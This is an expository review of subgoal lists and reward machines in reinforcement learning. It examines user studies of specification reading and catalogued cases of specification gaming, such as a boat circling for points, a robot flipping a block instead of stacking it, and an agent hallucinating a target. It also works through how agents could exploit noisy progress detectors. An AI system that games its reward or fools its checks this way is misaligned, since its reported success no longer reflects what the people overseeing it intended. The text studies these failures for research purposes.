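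Participants in Okudo and Yamada's study supplied ordered subgoals as hints alongside the original reward. Okudo and Yamada measured how fast agents learned, but not whether the subgoals were correct.

In the two navigation tasks, ten people each placed two subgoals on a map. Their subgoals were hardly better than random ones. In a building with four rooms, agents needed 36 practice runs on average to get the route below 50 steps with human subgoals, 38 with random subgoals and 54 with none. None of these differences was statistically significant. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65% of the random subgoals in this building lay on a best route, so most random choices were good ones.

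The choice mattered more for a robot arm that had to pick up a box and move it to a target. Five people wrote down how to teach the robot, after being told to teach it as they would their child. All five gave the same two subgoals, moving the gripper to where it could grasp the box and then grasping it. The arm reached a 60% success rate after 75 rounds of training with these subgoals, 175 with random subgoals and 110 with none. Only the difference from random subgoals was significant. The agreement between the five people is encouraging, but both of their subgoals are intermediate steps, and the task's original reward already specified where the box should go.

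People are less likely to divide a task into steps when they teach a robot by moving its arm. In *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*, Moorman, Singh and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people to teach a robot arm to mix soil for plants. They could demonstrate the whole task in one movement or save parts of it, such as scooping sand, to combine later. Without prompting, only 10 people (35.7%) divided the task.

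The others may still have thought in steps. The first mixture needed only two scoops of sand and one of manure, so there was little to gain from saving the parts. Varied mixtures and long, repetitive ones encouraged people to divide the task, as did written instructions with an example about cooking eggs. After reading the instructions, 24 of the 28 divided it, but only 7 divided it finely enough for the robot to handle new mixtures when the containers had moved.

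Most people taught the robot "pick and pour sand" as a single step. If someone then moved the sand, the robot would scoop at the old place and pour nothing into the bowl. Moorman and colleagues tested some of the demonstrations on ten tasks, seven of which were new to the robot. The robot solved three tasks using demonstrations of the whole job, seven using those with "pick and pour" steps, and all ten using those that separated picking from pouring. The participants who failed had divided the job into steps that made sense for a person, but the robot needed it divided differently.

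Training can fix this. In a second experiment with 24 people, everyone divided the task correctly after watching an expert teach parts of the same task. In a third, 28 people practised on several household tasks and watched the expert's solution after each one. By the end, they handled new tasks as well as people who had seen an expert video for that task. Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues report in *Investigating the Impact of Experience* that the clearest improvement came between the first task and the second. People who taught more separate parts also reported a lower workload, perhaps because they had to repeat less of their demonstrations.

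### Reading a specification back

Formal languages for subgoals, such as SPECTRL, would be safer if users could spot mistakes by reading a specification. Studies of temporal logic suggest that this is difficult. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) studied how students and researchers understood linear temporal logic (LTL), using three written surveys and one think-aloud round. According to the summary in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), people were fairly good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. They misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes left out an "always" or added one by accident.

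"Until" is confusing because it means something different in logic than in everyday speech. If someone tells a robot to stay in the mail room until the parcel arrives, most people would expect it to leave afterwards. The LTL formula lets it stay indefinitely, but also requires the parcel to arrive eventually. A plain subgoal list avoids some of these mistakes because the software adds the "eventually" to each item. But the user still has to understand the operators to add a rule such as "no lava until the egg".

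Siu and colleagues tested whether people could check specifications in signal temporal logic, which extends LTL with time limits and measured quantities such as distance. Their 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each participant looked at 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, with a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win for blue. If not, they had to say whether the specification was impossible to meet or allowed blue to lose.

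Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve the specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which are the most important to catch.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. But people were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those with more experience were especially prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues also searched the literature and found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

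Siu and colleagues report that earlier studies of Z, another specification language, had similar results. Students on a specification course recognised 89% of the symbols but interpreted only 63% of incomplete operations correctly. Trained computer scientists sometimes reasoned from everyday knowledge when a specification mentioned real objects. The same could easily happen with subgoals, because a reader who sees *delivered* will probably think of a proper delivery, whatever the detector checks.

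These scores are much lower than the 93% and 91% in the prediction test by Rani and colleagues, partly because the studies asked different questions. Rani and colleagues asked participants which of three videos fitted an objective, whereas Siu and colleagues asked whether all permitted plans were acceptable, which meant looking for an exception. A user checking whether a subgoal list is safe also has to look for exceptions, which is harder than recognising one example. For the delivery robot, a user can easily see that collecting the parcel, having it stamped and leaving it in the office satisfies the list, but would find it much harder to think of everything else that does.

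More readable wording may not make people much more accurate. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly with the specifications' length or complexity. People might do better with a three-line subgoal list, which is simpler than any of these specifications, but the near-English keywords in a language like SPECTRL are not evidence that they will.

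## Which known reward failures does a subgoal sequence prevent?

A subgoal sequence prevents one kind of failure well, where an agent repeatedly collects the same progress reward. It also removes some of the numbers that designers set badly. It offers little protection against faulty measurements or environment bugs, which cause several of the best-known failures.

### The boat that went in circles

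In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the course, but the game gives no direct reward for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to maximise the score, on the assumption that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

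Suppose the lagoon has a single target, worth 1, that returns every 10 steps. The course takes 50 steps and passes five such targets, one every 10 steps. To be more generous than the real game, suppose also that finishing earns a bonus of 5. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

- circling for ever: 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.904 / (1 − 0.904) ≈ 9.5
- finishing: 0.904 + 0.818 + 0.740 + 0.669 + 0.605 + 5 × 0.605 ≈ 6.8

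For the first 50 steps, the boat earns the same from targets either way. After that, it can take a bonus of 5 or keep circling, which is worth 9.5 at that point. Circling is therefore worth more unless the bonus is above 9.5. With γ = 0.999, the bonus would have to be above 99, and with three targets in the lagoon, about three times that. A designer can't work out the right bonus without knowing about the lagoon.

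If a reward machine lists the five targets and the finish in order and gives each reward only once, circling yields 0.9, for the first hit, and finishing still yields 6.8.

### Once, and in order

The machine makes two changes at the same time, and the table separates them.

| Reward rule | Circling | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every hit, 5 for finishing | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 1 for every hit, 20 for finishing | 9.5 | 15.8 |
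| 1 for the first hit on each target, in any order, and 5 for finishing | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| 1 for each target in the listed order, and 5 for finishing | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| 5 for finishing, nothing for targets | 0 | 3.0 |

Giving each reward only once is enough to stop the boat from circling, and requiring a fixed order adds nothing. An ordinary reward function can also stop it, either by giving a large enough bonus for finishing or by ignoring the targets and rewarding only the finish. Rewarding only the finish doesn't require a memory of past rewards, but the boat may never reach the finish by chance, which is a common problem with a single reward at the end.

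Order matters on a circuit where the start and the finish are the same line. Suppose the boat can turn round and cross the line after two steps. If only finishing is rewarded, this shortcut earns 4.9 and the full course earns 3.0. Rewarding every target hit makes the full course more competitive, but the finishing bonus must then be above 9.5 to prevent circling and below 10.0 to prevent the shortcut. An ordered list of subgoals prevents both, because crossing the line counts only after the fifth target, and the size of the bonus then hardly matters.

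A careful designer could get the same result by adding a flag to the boat's state for each target and ignoring the finish line until all five flags are set, which amounts to building a reward machine by hand. The advantage of the list is therefore that it counts each target only once and enforces the order without users having to think of either rule.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) attributes the boat's behavior to badly designed shaping that was not potential-based. But potential-based shaping can't repair a faulty reward, so if the score didn't reward winning the race, someone still had to specify that the boat should finish.

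### The bicycle and the soccer robot

An older case of the same failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated cyclist had to both keep its balance and reach a particular place. It got a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away.

Suppose the reward at each step equals the distance gained toward the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A cyclist riding in a small circle gains ground for half of each lap, and its average reward is 1/π (about a third) of what it would get by riding straight. Circling can still yield more reward in total because it can continue after a straight ride would have ended at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and no bonus for arriving, a perfect rider would head straight for the goal until it was about 38 steps away and then start circling. This matches the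 account by Marklund and colleagues, in which the bicycle circles the goal. In the version that Klassen quotes, it circled the starting point, perhaps because it had not yet learned to ride straight.

A list of subgoals would replace the reward for distance with markers along the route, each counted once. An agent could still collect extra reward by repeatedly approaching the next marker if the software rewarded every approach. Jothimurugan and colleagues' compiler avoids this by scoring only the closest approach within a stage, so a second approach earns nothing unless it gets closer than the first.

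Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that is supposed to score goals, where the designer adds a reward for touching the ball. The rewards for repeated touches can add up to more than the reward for scoring. With the subgoal sequence "the robot has the ball, then the ball is in the goal", touching the ball counts only the first time.

This causes a problem if an opponent takes the ball. The machine has already moved on to the second subgoal, so the robot gets no reward for winning the ball back, although it can't score without it. A potential that depended on whether the robot currently has the ball would handle this better, because the robot would lose the reward when it lost the ball and get it back when it recovered the ball.

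Marklund and colleagues explain when failures like these become severe. Their example has three states: a common state where the agent usually waits a long time, a means state with a true reward of −1, and an end state with a large reward M. The agent can stay in the means state indefinitely, but after reaching the end state it goes back to waiting.

Suppose M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. An agent that behaves as intended completes a cycle in about 102 steps and averages (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 1, a twentieth of the reward for the end. Under this reward, the intended behaviour averages about 0.21 and staying at the means averages 1, so the agent stays there. Its true average is then −1, the worst possible. A machine that rewards the means only once per cycle removes the incentive to stay, though it doesn't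 correct the designer's mistake about the means' value.

### Failures from the catalogue

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Dharna, Lu and colleagues separate failures of the reward from failures of the environment, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Sorting the failures into four groups is more useful for judging subgoal lists, because a list affects each group differently.

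| Kind | Case | What the agent did | Effect of an ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated collection | StarCraft shields | Let enemies recover their shields, then damaged them again | Prevents it if the subgoals are destroyed enemies |
| Repeated collection | Pokémon flowers | Stayed beside animated flowers and water that counted as new scenery | Prevents it if the subgoals are places or badges |
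| Badly set weights | NetHack camping | Killed monsters on the early levels instead of going deeper | Removes the reward for killing |
| Flawed measurement | Claw and camera | Held a claw between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to grip it | None if the same person judges the same view |
| Flawed measurement | Phantom crafting | Made items appear in its inventory without crafting them | Partial |
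| Flawed measurement | False Oracle | Hallucinated the character it was supposed to find | Partial |
| Environment bug | Hide-and-seek | Rode on top of boxes to get over walls | None |
| Environment bug | Simulated Doom | Moved in a way that stopped monsters from firing, which works only in the simulation | None |
| Environment bug | StarCraft hand-over | Left the battlefield so that the game's own software took over the fight | None |

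The table can't show what fraction of reward failures a subgoal list would prevent. Researchers share stories of these failures because the stories are surprising, so a catalogue of them isn't a representative sample.

The Pokémon agent shows that the once-only rule can fail when repeats go undetected. To encourage exploration, its designer stored the screens the agent had seen and rewarded only screens with no close match. This was already a once-only rule, but the flowers and water were always moving, so the comparison kept classing the same place as new. Raising the threshold for a new screen solved the problem. A list of subgoals likewise prevents repeated rewards only if its detectors can identify repeats.

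The StarCraft agents got a reward for any damage to enemy hit points or shields. Rewarding them only once for each enemy destroyed, in any order, would have stopped them from collecting extra reward by repeatedly damaging shields as they regenerated. An ordinary reward function could also prevent this, for example by counting damage only when an enemy's combined hit points and shields reach a new low.

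#### Numbers that add up

The aim of NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that researchers often train them on the game's score instead, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and new levels reached. If the subgoals were to reach each level in turn, get the amulet and return to the surface, an agent would gain nothing by staying on one level to collect points. But if it gets a reward for each new level and discounts later rewards, it might hurry down before it is strong enough to survive there.

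Even a tiny reward can lead an agent to neglect its task if the agent can collect it at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), agents played a sports game in which each point scored earned a reward of 2. The developers wanted more skating on the walls, so they gave the player with the ball a bonus of at most 0.003 for doing it. The agents stopped playing and skated on the wall. If the bonus arrived at every step, 667 steps on the highest part of the wall would earn as much as scoring a point.

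A subgoal list has no such bonus to set, but it can't express what these developers wanted either. They could leave wall skating out or require it before every goal, but they couldn't ask for more of it on the condition that it didn't hurt the team's chances. The game's main reward was already close to an ordered list. Agents got 0.05 times a checkpoint's number for passing it, and the developers reported trouble only when they added rewards for style.

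#### Conditions that only look true

Phantom crafting was a reward failure in Minecraft, where players need a crafting table before they can make a wooden pickaxe. If an agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item would appear without using any materials. The reward function counted the item even though the agent couldn't use it.

A fixed order offers some protection here. If the list is "crafting table, then pickaxe", an agent with a phantom table is stuck at the second stage, so the best policy is to make a real one. But the agent still has to discover this. The researchers thought phantom crafting was the main reason one version of their agent never learned even the earlier steps towards a pickaxe. A version first trained on the opening minutes of human games avoided phantom crafting. The order also doesn't protect the last item on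 the list, because no later stage would expose a phantom version of it.

The false Oracle is a harder case for supporters of subgoals, because the researchers had stated the task as a goal. The agent had to stand next to the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere on levels 4 to 9 of the NetHack dungeon. It succeeded 40% of the time, a rate no earlier method had reached, but it did so without leaving the first level. It found and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and standing next to it passed the success check.

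The list "on level 4 or deeper, then next to the Oracle" would have blocked this. The agent could still have looked for a mold on level 4, but only after crossing much of the dungeon. The first subgoal is unnecessary if the detector works, since nobody can meet the real Oracle on level 1. It would count as overspecification under Rani and colleagues' definitions, but it is useful as a second check on a weak detector. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego-stacking case where the condition itself was too loose, and a subgoal list using that condition would have had the same flaw.

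#### Goals reached by the wrong means

The two StarCraft cases come from the same test environment. Shield farming happened when agents were rewarded for damage. In the hand-over experiments, which had no such shaping reward, agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's fairly good built-in software fought the battle for them. The researchers mistook this for learning to fight because the agents' rewards kept rising.

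A list of destroyed enemies prevents shield farming, but it would give full reward for this, because the enemies really are destroyed and the detector correctly reports it. A user could add the condition "while the agents control the units", but only after thinking of the possibility. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary instead.

Subgoals leave the route to the agent, which is usually an advantage, but they give it no reason to avoid a route that exists only because of a bug. In hide-and-seek, the first playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it indefinitely. After the researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area, the seekers learned to ride on boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the outer walls at a particular angle. "The seeker can see a hider" is a good subgoal in all of these versions, but it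 does not rule out riding on boxes.

### A gap that can be counted

In most recorded cases, nobody can say exactly how far the stated reward was from the intended one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small world where this difference can be measured exactly. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four cells and a bin in another. It can carry one pile of dirt at a time to the bin or cover a pile with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, and the proxy reward is any increase in this count. The true reward is 1 for each pile in the bin.

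Osei also defined a cost that counts the two ways of cheating. Every pile that the robot deals with ends up in one of three ways:

| What happens to the pile | Proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts it in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and still has it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the total cost of any run is its total proxy reward minus its total true reward.

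The first robot trained for 500 runs on the proxy reward, with potential-based shaping to help it learn. After training, it covered two piles with rugs and delivered none. Osei reports a final sensor reading of 23 clean cells and a gap of 2. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the grid starts with 20 clean cells and covering two piles would raise the reading only to 22. The robot probably also picked up a third pile and kept it, which would make the gap 3.

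The second robot lost 2 for each unit of cost, so covering a pile left it 1 worse off. It delivered two piles, covered none and also ended with a reading of 23. Osei writes that it no longer abandoned any dirt, but the reported cost of 1 means that it was still holding a pile when the run ended, and the gap had only shrunk to 1.

The robots differed in more than the penalty. The second one trained for 800 runs, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The demonstrations evidently accounted for much of the improvement, and Osei doesn't report a test of the penalty alone.

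The equation also conflicts with Osei's claim that the penalty helps when the true reward isn't available for training. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, subtracting the cost once gives the true reward, so anyone who can detect both kinds of cheating could have rewarded the deliveries directly.

In this world, whether the robot covers dirt with rugs depends on the detector, not on whether the user specifies the task as a subgoal list or a reward function. With a detector for dirt in the bin, a user could list four deliveries as subgoals, and the robot would have no reason to use the rugs. A reward of 1 per delivery would work equally well. With only the cheap sensor, the obvious subgoal is "every cell looks clean", which the robot can achieve with four rugs.

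### What the advocates measured

To test whether a specification language reduces gaming, an experiment needs a second measure that doesn't affect the agent's reward, such as Osei's count of piles in the bin. Two papers recommend these languages partly because of gaming or related reward problems, but neither includes a measure of this kind.

Li and Belta's *Hierarchical Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning* opens with reward hacking and cites the boat as an example. Their method lets users write a task in temporal logic on two levels, with large tasks made up of smaller ones, and converts it into a reward. In their harder test, a simulated particle had to visit sub-regions of three large regions, some of them in a fixed order. The two-level version completed the task in 46 of 50 trials, compared with 10 for a version that used one long formula for the same task.

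"Completed" here means the run satisfied the formula. Li and Belta compared one temporal-logic reward with another and left out rewards from other sources because they thought the results would be hard to interpret. They expect that a designer who put enough effort into writing a reward by hand would end up with one close to theirs. The experiment shows that splitting a long formula into levels helps an agent learn.

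The paper doesn't describe what the agents did in the 40 failed trials of the one-level version, but the reward formula may have rewarded them for waiting outside a region instead of entering it. At each step, the agent gets a threshold distance minus its distance from the next region. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the task is to visit one region and then another 10 steps away. An agent that waits exactly 1 unit from the first region hasn't reached it and gets 0 per step. If it enters, it gets 1, then −8, −7, −6 and so on up to 0 on the way to the second region, and 1 on arrival, when the run ends. The total is −34, so under this formula the agent gets more reward by waiting outside forever.

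That would be reward gaming, even though software derived the reward from a correct specification. The two-level version adds 1 for each completed large task and multiplies the distance term by 0.2, which makes waiting less attractive. Li and Belta attribute the difference in results to the size of the state machines, which had at most 8 states in one version and 48 in the other. They may be right, since the one-level version learned to finish an easier task on a grid. Examining the failed runs would help determine the cause.

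Jothimurugan and colleagues designed their compiler so that an agent can't be rewarded repeatedly for the same subgoal. But their experiments, including the last, measured only how often the agent satisfied its specification and how many practice runs it needed. In that last test, a cart had to move right and then back while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The agent learned to do this, but the result can't show whether the specification included everything its author wanted.

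## How can an agent satisfy a subgoal without doing what was meant?

In a Lego experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot had to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside while the robot wasn't touching the block. Stacking the block raises its underside, but so does flipping it over. The robot learned to flip the block, which is much easier than stacking it.

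A subgoal based on the same measurement would have the same fault. The face that started on the bottom of a block is about one block's height above the table whether the block is stacked on another or flipped over. If the labelling function outputs *stacked* whenever that face reaches that height, the robot can complete its list of subgoals by flipping the block instead of stacking it. The robot trains on this output, which is only a proxy for what the user means by "stacked".

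Detector errors cause two problems. If the reward depends on the detector's reports, an error can change which behaviour earns the most reward, as it did for the Lego robot. More training then makes the agent better at the wrong behaviour. If the reward comes from a more accurate source and the agent uses the detector only to track its progress, the policy that earns the most reward is still the intended one, but the agent may never find it or may lose its place in the list of subgoals.

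### One false report is enough

A reward machine records each subgoal it has counted, which stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. But if a momentary error makes it count a subgoal the agent hasn't achieved, that subgoal stays counted.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera sometimes mistakes a shadow for a stamp. Each look at an unstamped parcel takes one step and has a 10% chance of producing a false report, independently of earlier looks. The trip by way of the stamping desk takes 40 steps, and a direct corridor to the office takes 15. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on delivery, the returns are

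- going to the desk: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67
- turning the parcel in front of the camera until *stamped* appears, then taking the corridor: 0.91 × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.78

The factor 0.91 is the average discount for the wait, pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ) with p = 0.1. The robot would therefore never visit the desk. Cheating has the higher return whenever the error rate is above about 3.5% per look, so a detector that is right on 96% of its looks at an unstamped parcel isn't accurate enough.

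The designer could require three positive reports in a row. If the errors are independent, the robot would need about 1,100 looks on average to get three false positives in a row by chance, and the desk would be the better choice. But if a smudge on the parcel causes the false report, the camera will probably repeat the error on all three looks.

### Digging, reversing and waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, studied agents that can't be sure which subgoals they have completed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, extended the experiments. The agents received correct rewards during training but had to judge their own progress from an imperfect detector. Both papers test two simple ways of doing this:

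- *Thresholding* treats a fact as true if the detector gives it a probability of at least 50%, and advances the machine accordingly.
- *Independent updating* keeps a probability for each machine state and revises it at every step, as if each report were new evidence.

In the mining task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, where the run ends. It can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite, so a detector estimates the probability that each square contains gold. For one pyrite square, the estimate was 60%. With thresholding, the robot typically dug there, counted the gold as found and went straight to the depot.

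With independent updating, the robot dug in the same squares repeatedly. If the detector gives a square a 30% chance of containing gold, the estimated chance of having found gold after k digs there is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The estimate should stay at 30%, because either every dig in that square produces gold or none does. Digging repeatedly also incurred no penalty, while each move incurred a small one.

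In the traffic-light task, an agent drives through a junction to collect a package and then returns home. It gets a penalty for running a red light, but only when it arrives home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so thresholding always records these crossings as legal, and the agent learned to reverse through whatever the colour of the light. If the light were red 40% of the time, about four in ten crossings would be violations, but none would be recorded. Agents that used independent updating, which kept track of the chance of a violation, waited for green.

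In the kitchen task, a household robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can check only from inside the kitchen. While it waits outside the kitchen, each chore's true chance of being done stays at 1/3. With independent updating, each step counts as a new chance, so the estimate after t steps is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, or about 87% after five steps.

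| Steps outside | Estimate for one chore | True chance | Estimate for all three | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 33% | 35% | 4% |
| 5 | 87% | 33% | 65% | 4% |
| 10 | 98% | 33% | 95% | 4% |

These agents wandered outside the kitchen and left the chores undone. Thresholding worked here, partly by luck. Since 1/3 is less than 1/2, it recorded every chore as undone, so the robot went in to look.

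Correct rewards didn't teach the agents better habits, though in principle they could have. Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector doesn't affect the best policy, because an agent can always use its full history instead. A perfect learner would therefore discover that waiting doesn't clean a kitchen. But learning from the history alone is hard, and agents with a memory but no estimate of their progress made little headway on any task. The other agents relied on the estimate they were given, even when it was misleading.

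### Estimating progress from the whole history

The fix in both papers is to train a neural network with a memory to predict the machine's state from everything the agent has seen and done. The training examples are labeled with the true state. In them, the kitchen never gets cleaner while the robot waits outside, so the network learns not to change its estimate during the wait. In the mining task, the grid was small enough for a simple rule that counted only the first dig in each square.

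In the 2022 experiments, agents with this network learned the traffic-light and kitchen tasks about as well as agents that always knew the true state. Thresholding and independent updating each made progress on one task and failed completely on the other. In 2024, Li and colleagues trained the networks on 2,000 runs of random behaviour per task. Agents using the new method again did almost as well as agents that knew the true state, including on a task where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal.

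The simpler methods also worked on the pillar task. The detectors were least certain when the car was barely close enough to a pillar to count as touching it, so the agents learned to drive closer. Because their rewards were correct, the agents had a reason to reduce the detectors' uncertainty instead of exploiting it.

Independent updating can fail even with the best possible detector. Suppose the delivery robot is holding a parcel face down, and the detector gives a 50% chance that it has a stamp, so the machine's estimate for the "stamped" state becomes 50%. The robot then turns the parcel over and sees no stamp. The estimate should fall to zero, but it stays at 50% or more because the machine has no transition from "stamped" back to "not stamped". A network that estimates the state from the whole history can correct this error.

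However, the fix needs true rewards and true machine states during training, which might come from a simulator or from people who label recorded runs. Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work, and warn that some events may be too rare for the network to learn. If the only available stamp detector is the faulty camera, the labels will contain the camera's mistakes and the agent will be rewarded for those mistakes.

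On the traffic-light task, GPT-4o was used as a ready-made detector and, combined with either of the simple methods, tracked the machine's state nearly as well as a detector trained for the purpose. But the test used recorded runs of an agent moving at random, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do against an agent that had learned to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Random errors

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of random errors in the detectors' reports. They trained agents with perfect detectors and correct, hand-made reward machines until the agents succeeded every time. Then they corrupted some of the reports by removing a fact or replacing it with a random one.

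In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button in one room and looks for a cookie that appears in one of two other rooms. In SymbolWorld, it sees a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, and must go to the matching symbol in the right room.

| Reports corrupted | CookieWorld success | SymbolWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

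Successful CookieWorld runs took about 37 steps, so a typical run at the 10% level had three or four wrong reports, most of which did no lasting harm. Agents that failed in CookieWorld ran out of time, while those that failed in SymbolWorld always went to the wrong symbol. If the first report of the instruction was wrong, the machine moved to the branch for a different task, and the agent carried out that task even if all later reports were correct.

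Nodari and Cerutti note that an attacker would need precise timing to cause this kind of failure, and that random noise produces such timing only occasionally. But if an agent trains with a faulty detector and an error at the right moment brings a reward, training will favour whatever actions produce that error, so the failure depends less on chance.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) used noisy detectors during training as well. Their agents also had to learn the reward machine from records of past runs instead of receiving it from a user.

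A detector that is rarely wrong can still produce many false reports. In one of their examples, a grid has 108 squares, two of which contain a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on squares with a machine and on squares without one. If the agent visits each square equally often, the sensor produces 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 true reports for every 0.01 × 106 = 1.06 false ones, so its reports of coffee are right only 65% of the time. The same can happen with any subgoal that is rarely true, and most subgoals are rarely true until the agent achieves them.

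Parac and colleagues used independent updating, so their agents could also become more certain by standing still. In the coffee example, the estimated chance of having reached the coffee machine rises from 65% to 88% and then 96% as the agent stays in place and keeps getting the same report. This could matter more here than in the kitchen task, because the agent's reward depends on its own estimate. Apart from any shaping reward, this reward is the increase in the estimated probability of success minus the increase in the estimated probability of failure, so an agent that overestimates its progress can receive too much reward. However, Parac and colleagues report little practical effect.

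With a 90% reliable sensor for the first subgoal, the agents did about as well on the office tasks as agents with a correct hand-made machine, though they took longer to learn. With 80% reliable sensors, they could handle sequences of up to three places, but did somewhat worse with four and much worse with five. If each place depended on a single reading, the chance of a run with no errors would be 51% for three places, 41% for four and 33% for five. Parac and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of clean, successful runs to learn the machine from. A user who writes the list of subgoals avoids that problem, but the agent can still lose track of which subgoal it is on.

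A correct list of subgoals can even be a disadvantage. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee-delivery task were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct one. The correct machine allowed coffee and office to occur together, so at every step there was a small chance of jumping straight to the end. These chances added up and could end a run early, but they added up more slowly with the learned machine.

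The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. For the delivery robot, someone would have to check every parcel that arrived at the office.

### Detectors learned from examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues removed the outside reward. Their agents learn detectors from labelled examples, then use them with a reward machine to calculate their own rewards. The experiments also measured true performance, without using it in training, which made it possible to see whether the agents were exploiting errors.

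In the harder of two test environments, a simulated robot arm could open two drawers and move three boxes. The researchers operated the arm by hand to record 350 runs. A hand-written program labelled each moment with eleven facts about which drawers were open, which boxes the arm was lifting, and which boxes were in which drawers. The recordings included failed grips and dropped boxes, so the detectors could also learn from near misses. No recording showed the arm deliberately handling more than one box.

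For comparison, the researchers used the same recordings to train a network that predicted the reward for each complete task. The table shows the true scores.

| Task | Best recorded run | Agent with separate detectors | Agent with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the red box for as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reveal the green box if a drawer hides it, then lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

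The agent with the learned reward found ways to score highly on its own network without achieving anything real. The separate detectors were much harder to exploit, and with them, higher scores on the agent's own measure went with better true performance.

The comparison came out this way because none of the recordings showed the arm picking up all three boxes in order, so the network for complete tasks had no examples of success to learn from. The separate detectors had many examples of each box being lifted, and the reward machine supplied the order. This is good evidence that the parts of a task are easier to learn from a small set of examples than a reward for the whole. But the labels came from a program that was already an accurate detector, which a user with a real robot arm probably wouldn't have.

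The method also needs recordings that cover the situations the agent will encounter. The researchers used 5,000 recordings in an easier grid world. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines only partly protect against reward hacking, because the facts can still be ambiguous.

### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is impossible to exploit a proxy. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

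J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under the proxy but makes the true result worse. The proxy is unhackable if the available policies include no such pair.

This standard is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose its actions with any mixture of probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. So any useful proxy that is even slightly wrong can in principle be hacked.

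This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state. The weights are the rewards, and later occurrences are discounted. Each return rises fastest when these frequencies change in a particular direction. If the directions for the two rewards differ even slightly, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can mix its actions freely can make such a change.

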